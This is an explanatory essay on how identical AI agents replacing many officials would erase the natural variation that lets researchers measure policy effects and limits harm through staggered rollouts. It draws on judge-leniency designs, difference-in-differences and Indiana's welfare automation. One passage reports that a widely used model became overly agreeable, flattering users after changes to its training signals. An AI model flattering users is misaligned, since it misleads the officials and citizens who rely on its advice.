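# Identical AI agents acting everywhere at once and the loss of natural variation

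## What changes when one model replaces many officials

Natural variation in public policy means differences that nobody planned as a test in when, where and how officials apply a policy. It arises because laws take effect through many busy people who differ from one another. One town may start a new benefit rule in March and another in June, or one caseworker may accept a handwritten rent receipt that a colleague would reject. Administrators have usually treated this variation as a defect, but it has sometimes kept a bad policy from reaching everyone before someone noticed the harm. It has also let researchers measure a policy's effects by comparing the people it reached with the people it missed.

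Governments have begun to give AI models some of the work that officials do, and a single model can work on every case in a country at the same time. If it applies a rule wrongly, it may do so everywhere at once.

### How a written rule becomes thousands of decisions

Later writers start from the account in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats are public employees, such as teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court staff, who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over what those citizens receive. Lipsky argued that their small individual decisions "add up to" the agency's policy, so public policy is found in "the crowded offices and daily encounters" of these workers as well as in the legislature.

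Officials keep some discretion because nobody can write a rule that covers every case. A welfare worker with a huge caseload cannot treat each person individually, so they sort people into types and develop a routine for each. Lipsky thought these routines could be fair at best, and slide into favouritism and stereotyping at worst.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials at the Dutch office for student grants worked before computers arrived. They knew many students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw one applicant arrive by car concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

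### Three kinds of unevenness, and what they may be good for

Suppose a national benefits agency decides 100,000 cases a day, 100 in each of its 1,000 offices. Legislators pass a new rule that nobody who receives "regular support" from relatives may claim benefits. They do not define regular support, so it is unclear whether a sister's weekly bag of groceries counts.

The offices will start applying the rule at different times, which economists call staggered adoption. One has trained its staff by the first Monday, while another waits weeks for the new forms. Regions will also apply the rule differently. A manager in one region circulates a note that groceries do not count, while staff in the next region, who get no such note, settle on the stricter view. Even two officials at neighbouring desks, with the same note, will decide similar cases differently because one is readier to believe claimants.

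Suppose the strict reading mistakenly cuts off people whom the legislators meant to help. The mistake affects fewer people at first because the offices adopt the reading at different times, and claimants at the late offices still get their money. The early offices become an unplanned pilot that reveals the policy's effects. This protects the other claimants only if news of the problem reaches the late offices before the new forms do.

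This unevenness also makes comparisons possible. If hardship rises in offices that have started applying the rule and stays level in similar offices that have not, the rule is a likely cause. Claimants at the offices still waiting to start are the comparison group, meaning similar cases to which the rule was not applied. Disagreement between officials also allows comparisons when chance decides which official gets a case. Economists use this in a method called the examiner design.

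Another benefit comes from having officials with different judgment in different places. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, take this point from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argued that officials' differing moral dispositions extend and correct one another, and so make room for questioning instructions and for whistle-blowing. Most staff in the benefits agency might apply the strict reading without questioning it, but one who grew up relying on groceries from a relative may see the problem in the first week and call head office. That call is a local warning, a sign of error that appears in one place before the policy has reached the others.

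Human officials are less varied than they may seem. Lipsky wrote the book partly to explain why service bureaucracies consistently favour some clients over others, against their own regulations. He argued that workers under the same pressures invent similar shortcuts. A thousand offices may therefore hold far fewer than a thousand independent opinions on the same question.

### How software moved discretion to the designers

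Computers had removed much of this unevenness from some agencies long before language models existed. The Dutch grants office bought its first machines in the mid-1960s, to store records and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the step before it, and by the early 1980s officials in most cases only accepted or rejected the decision the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that follows, citizens enter their own data, and no official sees an individual case unless somebody objects.

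Dutch officials also lost discretion over speeding fines. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge could weigh the circumstances. Afterwards cameras photographed the number plate and a central agency's computers sent out a fixed penalty. The new law no longer allowed a reduction for drivers who proved that a traffic sign had been missing.

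Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved to the system designers, lawyers and IT specialists who turn a statute into an algorithm. Somebody still has to decide what a vague term means, but now decides it once for everybody. For example, the people who built the student-grant system had to choose an interpretation of the travel-expenses rule, and the administrative court did not accept it.

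Changing a tool's settings can change outcomes even when the law stays the same. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes the tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to recommend whether to detain people. The agency removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations, which didn't require persuading individual officers to become stricter. One study estimated that the removal cut releases by half.

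### AI agents and their copies

Programmers hand-coded the Dutch systems' decision rules in advance. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of software from general-purpose systems, which include the large language models behind chatbots. Developers train general-purpose systems on broad data, and an agency then adapts them to a task, often just by writing instructions in ordinary language. An AI agent is usually a general-purpose model with tools attached. It can open a file, query a database or draft a letter, then use the result to choose its next step, repeating this many times without a person directing each step.

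A hand-coded program can apply only the distinctions its designers wrote into it, so any case they didn't foresee goes to a person or is handled wrongly. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Read and Ignore* that language-model agents exercise discretion themselves, facing the same open cases as a caseworker without the caseworker's professional norms or local knowledge. The question about the sister's groceries, which a designer would once have settled in advance, can again be decided case by case, but the same model now decides it in all 1,000 offices.

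A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) learned in training that control how it turns input into output. A computer can copy these numbers exactly, so a provider serves many offices by loading the same weights onto many machines. Each running copy receives the agency's instructions along with the case papers. Two copies in different towns therefore have the same weights and instructions, but they process different papers, and chance also affects their output because language models commonly pick each word partly at random.

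Researchers have to measure how alike their decisions are. Kozachek and Srivastava ran ten models in four simulated public-service workplaces, for a total of 2,400 runs. When they mapped the text that the agents produced, runs of the same model tended to lie close together, and the text varied more between models than between the four prompts. This is only weak evidence about eligibility decisions, because three of the prompts left the agent to find its own work (one was "Do what you want."), which is very different from deciding a benefit claim.

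Copies differ most plainly from staff in how they are updated. Changing the habits of 1,000 offices takes memos and training courses, and some people will ignore both. When a provider replaces the weights behind a service, or an agency edits one line of the shared instructions, every copy can run on the new version from the next case onward. The technology doesn't force an agency to update every copy at once. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), Amanda Renteria, the chief executive of the non-profit Code for America, recommends trying a program in small counties before going statewide. But an agency has to decide to stage a rollout this way, whereas changes among staff spread slowly without anyone planning it.

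The agency may not even choose when its model changes. Rystrøm and colleagues note that outside companies usually design and train general-purpose models, and that the organisations using them can no longer fully inspect or control them. The blogger prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, cites GPT-4o as a warning. In spring 2025 this widely used OpenAI model became too agreeable towards its users. OpenAI traced the problem to changes in the model's training signals, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and admitted that it had no specific test for the fault. Officials who relied on the model for advice would have received the same flattery as other users.

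### Monoculture and polyculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term is an analogy with farming, where one unexpected shock can ruin fields of a single crop. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, define it a little more strictly. In a monoculture, one algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain type, while in a polyculture different algorithms make different ones. This definition also covers human decision-makers, so a benefits agency with thousands of officials is a polyculture, even though they all work from one rulebook.

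In real cases, models replace officials to varying degrees. Michigan's health department uses one AI tool to check cases across the state in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides federal food aid. The tool runs on Google's Vertex AI platform and flags discrepancies before money goes out, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Staff could review only a small number of cases by hand. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool would let the department scan "every single case". It had already done 17,500 reviews in three months, and about 1,500 of them had turned up more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

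Eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision, so Michigan has one tool checking cases but many people deciding them. How much their decisions still vary depends on how often busy caseworkers overrule the tool. There is also reason to worry about wrongful refusals. A new federal law makes states with payment error rates above 6 per cent bear part of the programme's cost, and Michigan's rate was recently close to 10 per cent. That rate does not count wrongful refusals, so if the tool steered staff towards them, the figure the state has most reason to watch would not reveal the problem in any office.

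In September 2026, the US federal government launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about benefits and eligibility, with Google as technology partner. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). The chatbot cannot file applications, but a wrong answer could discourage eligible people in any state from applying.

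### The dispute

People who welcome uniformity can point to the girl who got a smaller grant because she could sew. They can argue that like cases should be treated alike, and that a family's income should not depend on which official handles its case. Bovens and Zouridis write that an expert system "will not look out the window" to see whether the applicant came by car. They cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because outcomes trace back to one ranking rather than the interaction of many.

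The opposing case is partly political. In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, the law professor Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracy depends on friction from officials who argue, object and stall. Livermore acknowledges that this friction has drawbacks, as in criminal sentencing, where the chance assignment of a prosecutor or judge can make the difference between years in prison and supervised release. Schmitz and Bryson cite the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's concern that AI systems with identical dispositions would endanger the plurality that Zacka valued. Schmitz and Bryson think even this description understates the problem, because it assumes a staff of separate but identical workers when there are no separate workers.

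Hedden and Raghavan reject the most common objections to monoculture, but they accept that several different algorithms, each as good as the single one, have an informational advantage over it. Combining their judgments can produce a better one, and together they are more likely to try options whose value is still uncertain. A single system that combined all of them could do at least as well, but Hedden and Raghavan leave open whether anyone could build one in practice. For the benefits agency, the disagreement is over how much it was learning from its own inconsistency about "regular support", and whether it could learn as much on purpose, with less harm to the claimants who got the wrong answer.

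## How disagreement among officials created comparison groups

Some of the oldest evidence of how differently officials can treat similar cases comes from courts. *Individual Differences in the Sentencing Tendencies of Judges* (Gaudet, Harris and St. John, 1933) examined 7,442 sentences that six judges in one New Jersey county passed over nine years. The judges took cases in rotation, so chance largely decided who sentenced whom, and each judge should have faced a similar mix of crimes and criminals. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7 per cent of convicts and the most lenient 33.6 per cent. Changes over time don't explain such gaps, because three of the judges sat together for several years, and one of them imprisoned 53 per cent while the other two imprisoned 34 and 36 per cent.

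New Jersey was not unusual. Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* that the average sentences of two typical federal judges with comparable caseloads differed by about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87.

Gaudet and colleagues admitted that they had no good evidence on which kind of sentence worked best, and they did not follow the convicts after sentencing. But the rotation had already accomplished the hardest part of an experiment by creating large groups of similar convicts, with members of some groups sent to prison far more often than members of others. Anyone who traced those groups a few years later could have learned how prison affected the convicts.

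The same inconsistency misleads researchers who ignore it. Criminologists had compared city and country offenders by counting how many of each had been in a reformatory. Gaudet and colleagues pointed out that such counts mean little unless city and country judges are equally willing to send offenders to reformatories.

### From a sentencing lottery to a measured effect

Judges tend to imprison people with longer criminal records, who might have struggled to find work anyway. Comparing people who went to prison with people who did not is therefore a poor way to learn whether prison makes it harder to hold a job later, a problem economists call selection bias. The examiner design avoids it by comparing everyone a severe judge sentenced, imprisoned or not, with everyone a lenient judge sentenced.

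If the two New Jersey judges at the extremes had each sentenced 1,000 people, the severe judge would have imprisoned 577 and the lenient one 336, a difference of 241. Suppose, using invented figures, that 47.6 per cent of the severe judge's convicts had jobs three years later, against 50.0 per cent of the lenient judge's. There would then be 24 fewer people in work for 241 more imprisoned. Dividing 24 by 241 gives about 0.10, so each additional imprisonment would have lowered the chance of having a job by about 10 percentage points.

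Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, give the general formula for any number of judges:

effect = Cov(Y, p(J)) / Cov(D, p(J))

- Y is the outcome: 1 for a convict who later has a job, 0 for one who does not.
- D is the treatment: 1 for a convict who went to prison, 0 for one who did not.
- J is the judge who drew the case.
- p(J) is that judge's propensity, the share of their cases in which they choose prison.
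- Cov is covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. For each convict, take the distance of each quantity from its average and multiply the two distances, then average the products over all convicts.

With equal caseloads, the two judges' propensities average 45.65 per cent, and each judge is 12.05 points from that average. Employment averages 48.8 per cent, and is 1.2 points below that average in the group of the judge with the higher propensity and 1.2 points above it in the other group. The numerator of the formula is −0.012 × 0.1205, or about −0.00145, and the denominator is 0.1205 × 0.1205, or about 0.0145. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives −0.0996, the same 10-point fall.

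### What has to be true for the answer to be right

The design depends on assigning cases randomly, so that the convicts who come before each judge differ only by chance. Lawyers told Gaudet and colleagues that some repeat offenders avoided the judge the rotation gave them. A defendant about to be sentenced by a severe judge would change their plea, which postponed the sentencing and probably brought a different judge. If defendants with good lawyers did this more often and were also more employable, lenient judges would have sentenced more employable convicts, and prison would look more harmful than it was. Researchers test for this by checking whether the convicts' recorded traits, such as age and criminal history, differ from judge to judge, but they can't check traits that nobody recorded.

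The comparison also requires that judges affect the outcome only through the decision under study, a condition called the exclusion restriction. A judge who imprisons more people may well impose longer terms too. Some of the 24 missing jobs could then be due to longer terms for people whom both judges would have imprisoned. Chyn and colleagues give the example of bail judges who also decide whether a defendant gets a public defender. If the judges who release more people also appoint more defenders, a comparison between judges mixes the effect of release with the effect of having a defender.

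The formula also assumes monotonicity, which means that the severe judge would imprison everyone the lenient judge would, and some others. The 241 extra prisoners are then specific people, and the 10 points is the average effect on them. The formula can be badly wrong when judges are strict about different things. Suppose the severe judge imprisons 291 people whom the lenient judge would free, but frees 50 whom the lenient judge would imprison. The difference is still 241. If prison lowers employment by 10 points among the 291 and by 60 points among the 50, the first group loses about 29 jobs and the second loses 30. The severe judge's convicts therefore end up with slightly more jobs than the lenient judge's, and the formula gives a small positive effect even though prison lowered employment in both groups.

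Finally, the judges must differ enough in how often they choose prison. The severest New Jersey judge actually sentenced 1,489 people and the most lenient 1,693. With groups of that size, luck alone could easily produce a 2.4-point gap in employment. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the invented 10-point fall would run from a fall of about 24 points to a rise of about 4. If the judges' imprisonment rates were half as far apart, an equally precise estimate would require four times as many cases. If the rates were only 2.4 points apart, it would require a hundred times as many, or more than 300,000.

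A court or agency starts to lose information well before its officials all decide the same way. Even an AI tool that only recommends decisions would bring officials' rates closer together if most of them usually followed it, and that would make any effect harder to measure.

### When one model decides every case

Suppose the six judges were replaced by six copies of one model, all with the same instructions, and each copy imprisoned, say, 45 per cent of the convicts it sentenced. The propensity p(J) would then be 45 per cent for every convict in the county. Because it would never differ from its average, both covariances would be zero. The formula would become zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and collecting more cases would not help. Random variation in a model's output from one run to the next would not help either, because no copy would be stricter than another on average.

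Chyn and colleagues note that human judges can have the same problem. Their propensities may not differ if they all see the same information and a rule or formula dictates their decisions.

The court in this county would still have records of who went to prison and who later found work. But the model would have chosen whom to imprison using facts that are also related to employment, so comparing people who went to prison with those who didn't would bring back selection bias. Researchers could no longer compare people assigned to strict and lenient decision-makers, though they could still make some other comparisons, such as between people just above and just below a scoring algorithm's cutoff.

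### What researchers learned from strict and lenient officials

Chyn and colleagues count at least 136 studies that use the examiner design. The examiners in these studies include child-protection workers who place children in foster care, radiologists who diagnose pneumonia, and International Monetary Fund mission chiefs whose growth forecasts vary in optimism.

One of the largest studies looked at Social Security Disability Insurance, which pays Americans whose impairments keep them from substantial work. Critics have long suspected that it draws people out of jobs they could still do. Three years after the first decision, around 50 per cent of the applicants who never got benefits were working, compared with about 13 per cent of those who did. But examiners are supposed to turn down people who are able to work, so this gap alone doesn't show that the benefits keep people from working.

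Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work*, used disagreements among examiners to create comparison groups. In nearly all cases at the offices they interviewed, a computer assigned each new file to the next available examiner. They studied about 2.2 million applications from 2005 and 2006, decided by about 8,700 examiners. Even excluding the highest and lowest 1 per cent, the examiners' approval rates ranged from 17 to 64 per cent.

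Each examiner had decided only about 250 of these cases, so each applicant's own decision slightly affected the examiner's approval rate. An applicant in very poor health is likely to be approved, which raises the rate, and is also unlikely to work later. The rate therefore picks up some of the selection bias that the design is meant to remove. Maestas and colleagues dealt with this by calculating the rate for each applicant from the examiner's other cases. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) shows that without such a step the estimate is biased towards the naive comparison, especially when there are many examiners with few cases each.

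Maestas and colleagues estimated that 57 per cent of applicants would eventually get benefits whichever examiner they were assigned, because refused applicants can appeal. Another 20 per cent would never get them. For the remaining 23 per cent, the result depended on the examiner. If people in this group had not received benefits, their employment rate two years later would have been 28 percentage points higher. The effect ranged from zero for those with the most severe impairments to 50 percentage points for those with the least severe.

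A government considering slightly stricter criteria needs to know about this group, because these are the people whose results would change. The estimate is much less useful for predicting what abolishing the programme would do, since that would also affect the 57 per cent on whom all the examiners in effect agreed.

Bail judges, who decide whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail, supplied another set of comparisons. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, found that detention made conviction more likely, mainly by increasing guilty pleas. It also reduced formal employment but had no net effect on future crime. Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*, put the fall in employment at nearly 10 percentage points. They calculated that three days in jail cost a person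 $29,000 on average over a working life, but warned that the underlying estimates were noisy.

Bail is mainly meant to ensure that defendants return to court, and detention does reduce missed court dates. An official who tracked only missed dates would have thought the system was working well, and would not have seen the extra guilty pleas or the lost jobs. Perhaps the best argument for inconsistency is that judges' disagreement about whom to detain revealed these harms, which were not part of anyone's target.

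It is less clear how much detention raises convictions. Stevenson (2016) estimated an increase of 6.6 percentage points. Chyn and colleagues analysed 91,282 weekend cases decided by 146 judges in Miami and found that releasing a defendant lowered the chance of conviction by 43.1 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 83 points. Both studies found that detention raises convictions, but a legislator could not get a reliable figure for the increase from them.

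Monotonicity is also doubtful in bail courts. In Stevenson's data, the magistrate who was most lenient on shoplifting was the strictest on robbery. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) tested data from Stevenson's later published study and rejected the design's assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. Chyn and colleagues ran a different test on the Miami cases and rejected the strict versions of monotonicity and the exclusion restriction, taken together.

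The estimates can still be useful, because a weaker condition may be enough. For each defendant, the judges who would detain that person need only be at least as strict, on average, as the judges who would not. Chyn and colleagues found no sign that the Miami judges violated this condition. They also cite research by Henrik Sigstad on panels of judges who decide the same case together. These judges often violated the strict version of monotonicity, but violated the weaker one much less often. The design can therefore work despite some disagreement about which cases are serious, as long as strict judges are stricter with most kinds of defendant.

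### What the offices that start late make visible

Staggered adoption allows comparisons even if every official applies a rule identically. The usual method is called difference-in-differences.

In the benefits agency example, the new rule counts against claimants who receive "regular support" from relatives. Half of the agency's 1,000 offices start applying it in March, while the rest are still waiting for the forms. Before March, both halves approve 60 per cent of claims. By May, approvals have fallen to 50 per cent in the offices with the rule and 56 per cent in the offices without it. The 4-point fall in the offices without the rule must have another cause, perhaps a seasonal rise in hiring that has left fewer people who qualify. That cause presumably affected the other offices too, so subtracting 4 points from their 10-point fall leaves 6 points for the rule.

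If every office had started on the same day, the agency would have seen only the 10-point fall. It could not have told how much of that fall would have happened without the rule, and might have overstated the rule's effect by two-thirds.

Starting a rule everywhere at once can also hide its harm completely. Suppose a factory closure had raised the approval rate by 4 percentage points in the offices without the rule, while the rate stayed level in the offices with it. The rule would then be denying benefits to 4 in every 100 claimants. If all the offices had adopted the rule together, the national approval rate would not have changed, and nobody looking at it would have had reason to investigate.

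The subtraction is right only if approvals in the early and late offices would have moved in parallel without the rule. Researchers usually check whether they did so in earlier months. The assumption would fail if head office had sent the forms first to offices where approvals were already falling. It would also fail if claimants refused by an early office then applied at a late one, because the late offices would no longer show what happens without the rule.

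Maestas and colleagues describe a similar study published by Jonathan Gruber and Jeffrey Kubik in 1997. In the late 1970s, federal policy changes led states to approve fewer disability claims, but approvals fell further in some states than in others. Gruber and Kubik used these differences to estimate that, among older men whom examiners approved at the first stage, 8.9 per cent more would have been in the labour force if they had been refused. They could not tell how many refused men later won benefits on appeal, so the figure measures the effect of the first decision, not of the benefits themselves.

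Staggered adoption can create comparison groups for automation too, as it did when Indiana moved its welfare offices to a new system in stages.

### Answers that arrive years later

These studies are much less useful as warnings, because they appeared years after the decisions they examined. Research on the labour-market effects of the tightening in the late 1970s was published about 20 years afterwards. Maestas and colleagues studied decisions from 2005 and 2006, released a first version in December 2010 and published the final article in August 2013. The bail data for Miami cover 2006 to 2014. Dobbie and colleagues circulated their paper in 2016 and published it in a journal in February 2018. By then, courts had finished the cases of nearly all the defendants in the study.

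In 1933, Gaudet and colleagues reported that New Jersey judges differed in the sentences they gave, and said that they did not know which sentences worked. For the next 73 years, judges' inconsistency continued to put some people in prison and not others, creating comparison groups that hardly anyone used to find out what prison did. Chyn and colleagues describe Jeffrey Kling's 2006 study of how the length of prison terms affected later earnings as pioneering. Researchers can learn from unequal treatment only if somebody records which official decided each case, follows people afterwards and has the time and money to do the analysis. Gaudet and colleagues had planned a much larger study but stopped when they could not raise the funds.

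Some of the delay comes from academic habits. In *Publishing Economics*, Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022) found that economics journals take much longer to publish than natural science journals, and that authors' slow revisions account for much of the lag. An agency that analysed its own records could skip journal publication, but some early findings change before they are published. In the first version of the disability study, the estimated effect on employment ranged from 10 to 60 percentage points, depending on the severity of the impairment. In the published version, it ranged from zero to 50.

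The rest of the delay is harder to remove, because the outcomes take time. Maestas and colleagues measured employment at least two years after each decision. Applicants appealing a refusal had a reason to keep their earnings low, and a hearing before a judge typically came more than two years after the application.

Late findings are still useful when a policy lasts for decades. US police arrest more than 10 million people a year, and courts must keep deciding which of them to detain, so a finding from 2018 can still help future defendants. But a late finding is little use to a claimant who has just lost their benefits because an office misread a rule. That claimant needs someone to notice the mistake within weeks.

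An agency could get an answer that quickly by comparing early and late offices, as long as it chose an outcome that shows up soon. It knows its own approval rates the same day and could learn about missed rent within a month or two. Someone at head office would have to make the comparison while the late offices were still waiting for their forms.

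## How uneven timing limited the harm done before an error was noticed

In July 2008, Indiana was moving its welfare offices onto an automated system run by IBM, one group of counties at a time. That month Glenn Cardwell, a former county welfare director, compared the counties' enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Since May 2007 it had fallen by more than 4 per cent in the 12 counties that switched first and grown by 2.7 per cent in the other 80, according to a news report quoted in the Animals Within Animals blog post *welfare privatization halted* (2008). By July 2008, 59 of the state's 92 counties had switched, and the remaining 33 never did.

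Those 33 counties are good evidence that slow, uneven adoption can protect people, because the first places to adopt become an accidental pilot. But the state kept expanding even though the pilot's faults were visible within months.

### Indiana's welfare automation

In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to replace what Governor Mitch Daniels called "America's worst welfare system" (Heinrich and Malatesta, 2022, *Postmortem on a Public Sector Contract Collapse*). Until then, each family had a caseworker in the county office. The new system had people apply online or by phone and send their documents to a processing centre, where whichever worker was free took the next task from a computerised queue. State officials still made the final decisions. The software had none of a language model's discretion, but it put many counties' cases through a single process.

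*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes callers who could not get through and applications that could be refused over one missing document, with letters that did not say what the mistake was. Call-centre staff who had fallen behind sometimes recommended refusals to make their work look timely. One woman lost her benefits after missing an interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had phoned to explain.

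In October 2007 the system reached its first 12 counties, which held about a tenth of the state's caseload. By February the number of households receiving food stamps had dropped by more than 7 per cent in the county around Muncie, the largest city in those counties, according to The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?*. Requests for food assistance had risen by 4 per cent across Indiana. In May a local official, Kay Walker, organised a public meeting where dozens of recipients testified before 500 people. One of them, a diabetic mother of three, had been unable to afford insulin for seven months.

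Others had complained earlier. In March, advocates for welfare recipients asked the governor and the legislature to investigate and, if necessary, stop the expansion. The chairman of one group called the system "a dam ready to explode", according to the Indiana Daily Student's *27 Indiana counties next up for privatized welfare* (2008). The state had also recruited 218 voluntary agencies, including food pantries and homeless shelters, to help applicants in the first counties. Mitch Roob, who ran the state's welfare agency, acknowledged that some of these voluntary agencies had reported wrongful refusals.

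The agency expanded anyway, adding 27 counties on 24 March and another 20 by 19 May. It later said in a court filing that it had noticed problems soon after the start and suggested a delay, but dropped the suggestion when IBM promised that a larger operation would run more efficiently. The agency was suing IBM for more than $1.3 billion when it said this, and the Indianapolis Business Journal noted that the filing appeared to contradict officials' earlier public statements. Still, something had slowed the expansion, since the second stage had originally been due in January, in an area twice as large.

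Expansion stopped in June 2008, when floods hit the state and the agency turned to emergency food aid. In late July the federal Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees food stamps, recommended a delay because applicants were waiting too long. In the counties on the new system, the share of applications approved within 30 days had fallen from 85 per cent to less than half, according to Government Technology's *Indiana Welfare Automation Project Experiences Growing Pains* (2008). Roob replied that the floods had already halted the rollout. A new agency head, Anne Murphy, formally halted it in January 2009 because of IBM's performance, and Daniels cancelled the contract that October. The floods may have caused the first six months of the pause, but the complaints probably kept the expansion from restarting.

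### How much of the staggering was planned

Indiana's rollout was uneven partly by design. State officials called the first 12 counties a pilot and put off the most populous counties because they expected the switch to be harder there. But they meant to cover the whole state, and nobody planned to leave 33 counties out as a comparison group.

One part of the reform happened statewide at once. In March 2007, seven months before the first county switched, the state transferred about 1,500 of its 2,200 welfare staff to the contractors, so even counties that never got the new system lost state caseworkers. This made the reform much harder to undo, and one critic told the Indianapolis Business Journal that it was "unthinkable to pull the plug" because the contractors now ran everything. The 59 counties stayed on the system for about a year and a half after expansion stopped.

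Indiana also had a warning from Texas, where a small pilot of a similar system mistakenly marked 27,000 children's public health insurance as expired, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States stumble privatizing social services* (2006). Texas postponed its expansion indefinitely and cancelled the contract in March 2007. Indiana transferred its caseworkers about a week later, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Outsourcing plan for Indiana's welfare system begins with state workers' switch* (2007). Starting with a pilot had protected most Texans, but not people in Indiana, where officials blamed the Texas failure on inexperienced call-centre workers there.

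### What the late counties were spared

Wu and Meyer compared the counties by difference-in-differences, using records of nearly 3 million recipients. They left out the two most populous counties, which had never switched and were too unlike the rest for a fair comparison. One year after automation, enrolment was lower than it would otherwise have been, by 15 per cent in SNAP (the current name for food stamps), 24 per cent in Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash aid, and 4 per cent in Medicaid.

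The programmes differed mainly in how often people had to prove their eligibility again. TANF recipients did so every six months and reported income changes in between, while Medicaid recipients typically did so once a year. Each renewal was another chance for the system to lose a document.

Some of the people who disappeared from the rolls had not been entitled to benefits. Overpayments of food stamps fell sharply in Indiana after 2008, and the people the system kept from enrolling tended to be better off than earlier entrants. But those who dropped out after enrolling tended to be poorer and more often disabled than people who had left before. The share of food stamp refusals and closures that were wrong rose to just over 13 per cent in the 2008 fiscal year, more than double the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011).

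State totals would have hidden the damage, because a recession had made many more people eligible for food stamps. The Reason Foundation reports that the number of recipients in Indiana rose from 584,000 in April 2007 to 695,000 two years later. Murphy blamed the system's troubles on the recession and the floods, but the counties that had not switched went through the same recession.

According to Wu and Meyer's figures, the 59 automated counties held 48 per cent of the state's caseload, though a 2009 report in the Indianapolis Business Journal put their share at little more than a third. If the other counties had also lost 15 per cent of their food stamp recipients, about 45,000 more people would have been without food aid, based on the 2007 total. This rough guess could be too low, since officials had expected the large counties to struggle most.

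The staggered start spared about half the caseload. If the agency had stopped when advocates asked it to in March 2008, it would have spared nine-tenths. Late adoption also seems to have reduced the harm in counties that did switch, since enrolment fell less in the second and third groups than in the first. Wu and Meyer suggest that the later counties had more time to prepare, but also that they used the system for less time before the contract ended.

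The third group of counties joined no more than eight weeks after the second. Roob treated 60 days as the longest acceptable wait for a food stamp decision, so someone who applied on the second group's first day could still have been waiting when the third group switched. The agency was expanding again before the results of the previous expansion could come in.

### Counting the harm before the alarm

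The benefits agency example can show how many people such a delay harms. Suppose a new rule wrongly denies 1 case in 500. Each of the 1,000 offices decides 100 cases a day, so each makes one such mistake every five days on average. Each mistake surfaces 60 days later, perhaps when the claimant wins an appeal. Head office adds up the mistakes that have surfaced across all the offices and withdraws the rule everywhere at the end of the day on which the total reaches 100. The exposure before detection is the number of people harmed by then.

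If all the offices start together, they make 200 mistakes a day. The first day's mistakes surface on day 61 and raise the alarm. By then the offices have made 12,200 mistakes.

If 10 offices start each day instead, they make 2 mistakes on day 1, 4 on day 2, 6 on day 3, and so on. The total passes 100 on day 10, when it reaches 110, and the last of these mistakes surface on day 70. The alarm comes nine days later than with a uniform start, but the offices have made only 4,970 mistakes by then.

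| Offices starting each day | Day of alarm, with a 60-day delay | Wrong denials by then | Wrong denials if mistakes surface at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 61 | 12,200 | 200 |
| 10 | 70 | 4,970 | 110 |
| 2 | 82 | about 1,360 | about 100 |

Adopting a rule everywhere at once raises the alarm soonest but still does the most harm. The first row corresponds to an AI model whose copies all adopt a new instruction on the same morning. The last column shows how much of the difference comes from the delay before mistakes surface. Without that delay, the fastest start harms only about 100 more people than the slowest, because the alarm stops the rule almost as soon as the rule has done enough harm to trigger it.

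For a staggered start, a short formula gives nearly the same answers:

harm ≈ K × (1 + L/n)²

When offices start at different times, the harm is about K(1 + L/n)², where K is the number of surfaced mistakes that raises the alarm, L is the delay in days, and n is the number of days the offices take to make their first K mistakes. The formula has a square because the number of offices grows over time, so the total number of mistakes grows with the square of the time. If 10 offices start each day, K is 100 and L is 60, then n is about 10 and the harm is about 4,900. If all the offices start at once, the total grows only in proportion to time, so the harm is about K(1 + L/n). But n is then just half a day, which raises the harm to about 12,100. With no delay, the harm is about K however the offices start.

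A very long delay also removes most of the advantage. If mistakes took a year to surface, all the offices in the 10-a-day rollout would have joined by day 100, long before anyone noticed a problem. The rule would harm 65,100 people, compared with 73,200 with a uniform start. Uneven timing protects many people only if many offices are still waiting to join when the first mistakes are noticed.

### What the calculation takes for granted

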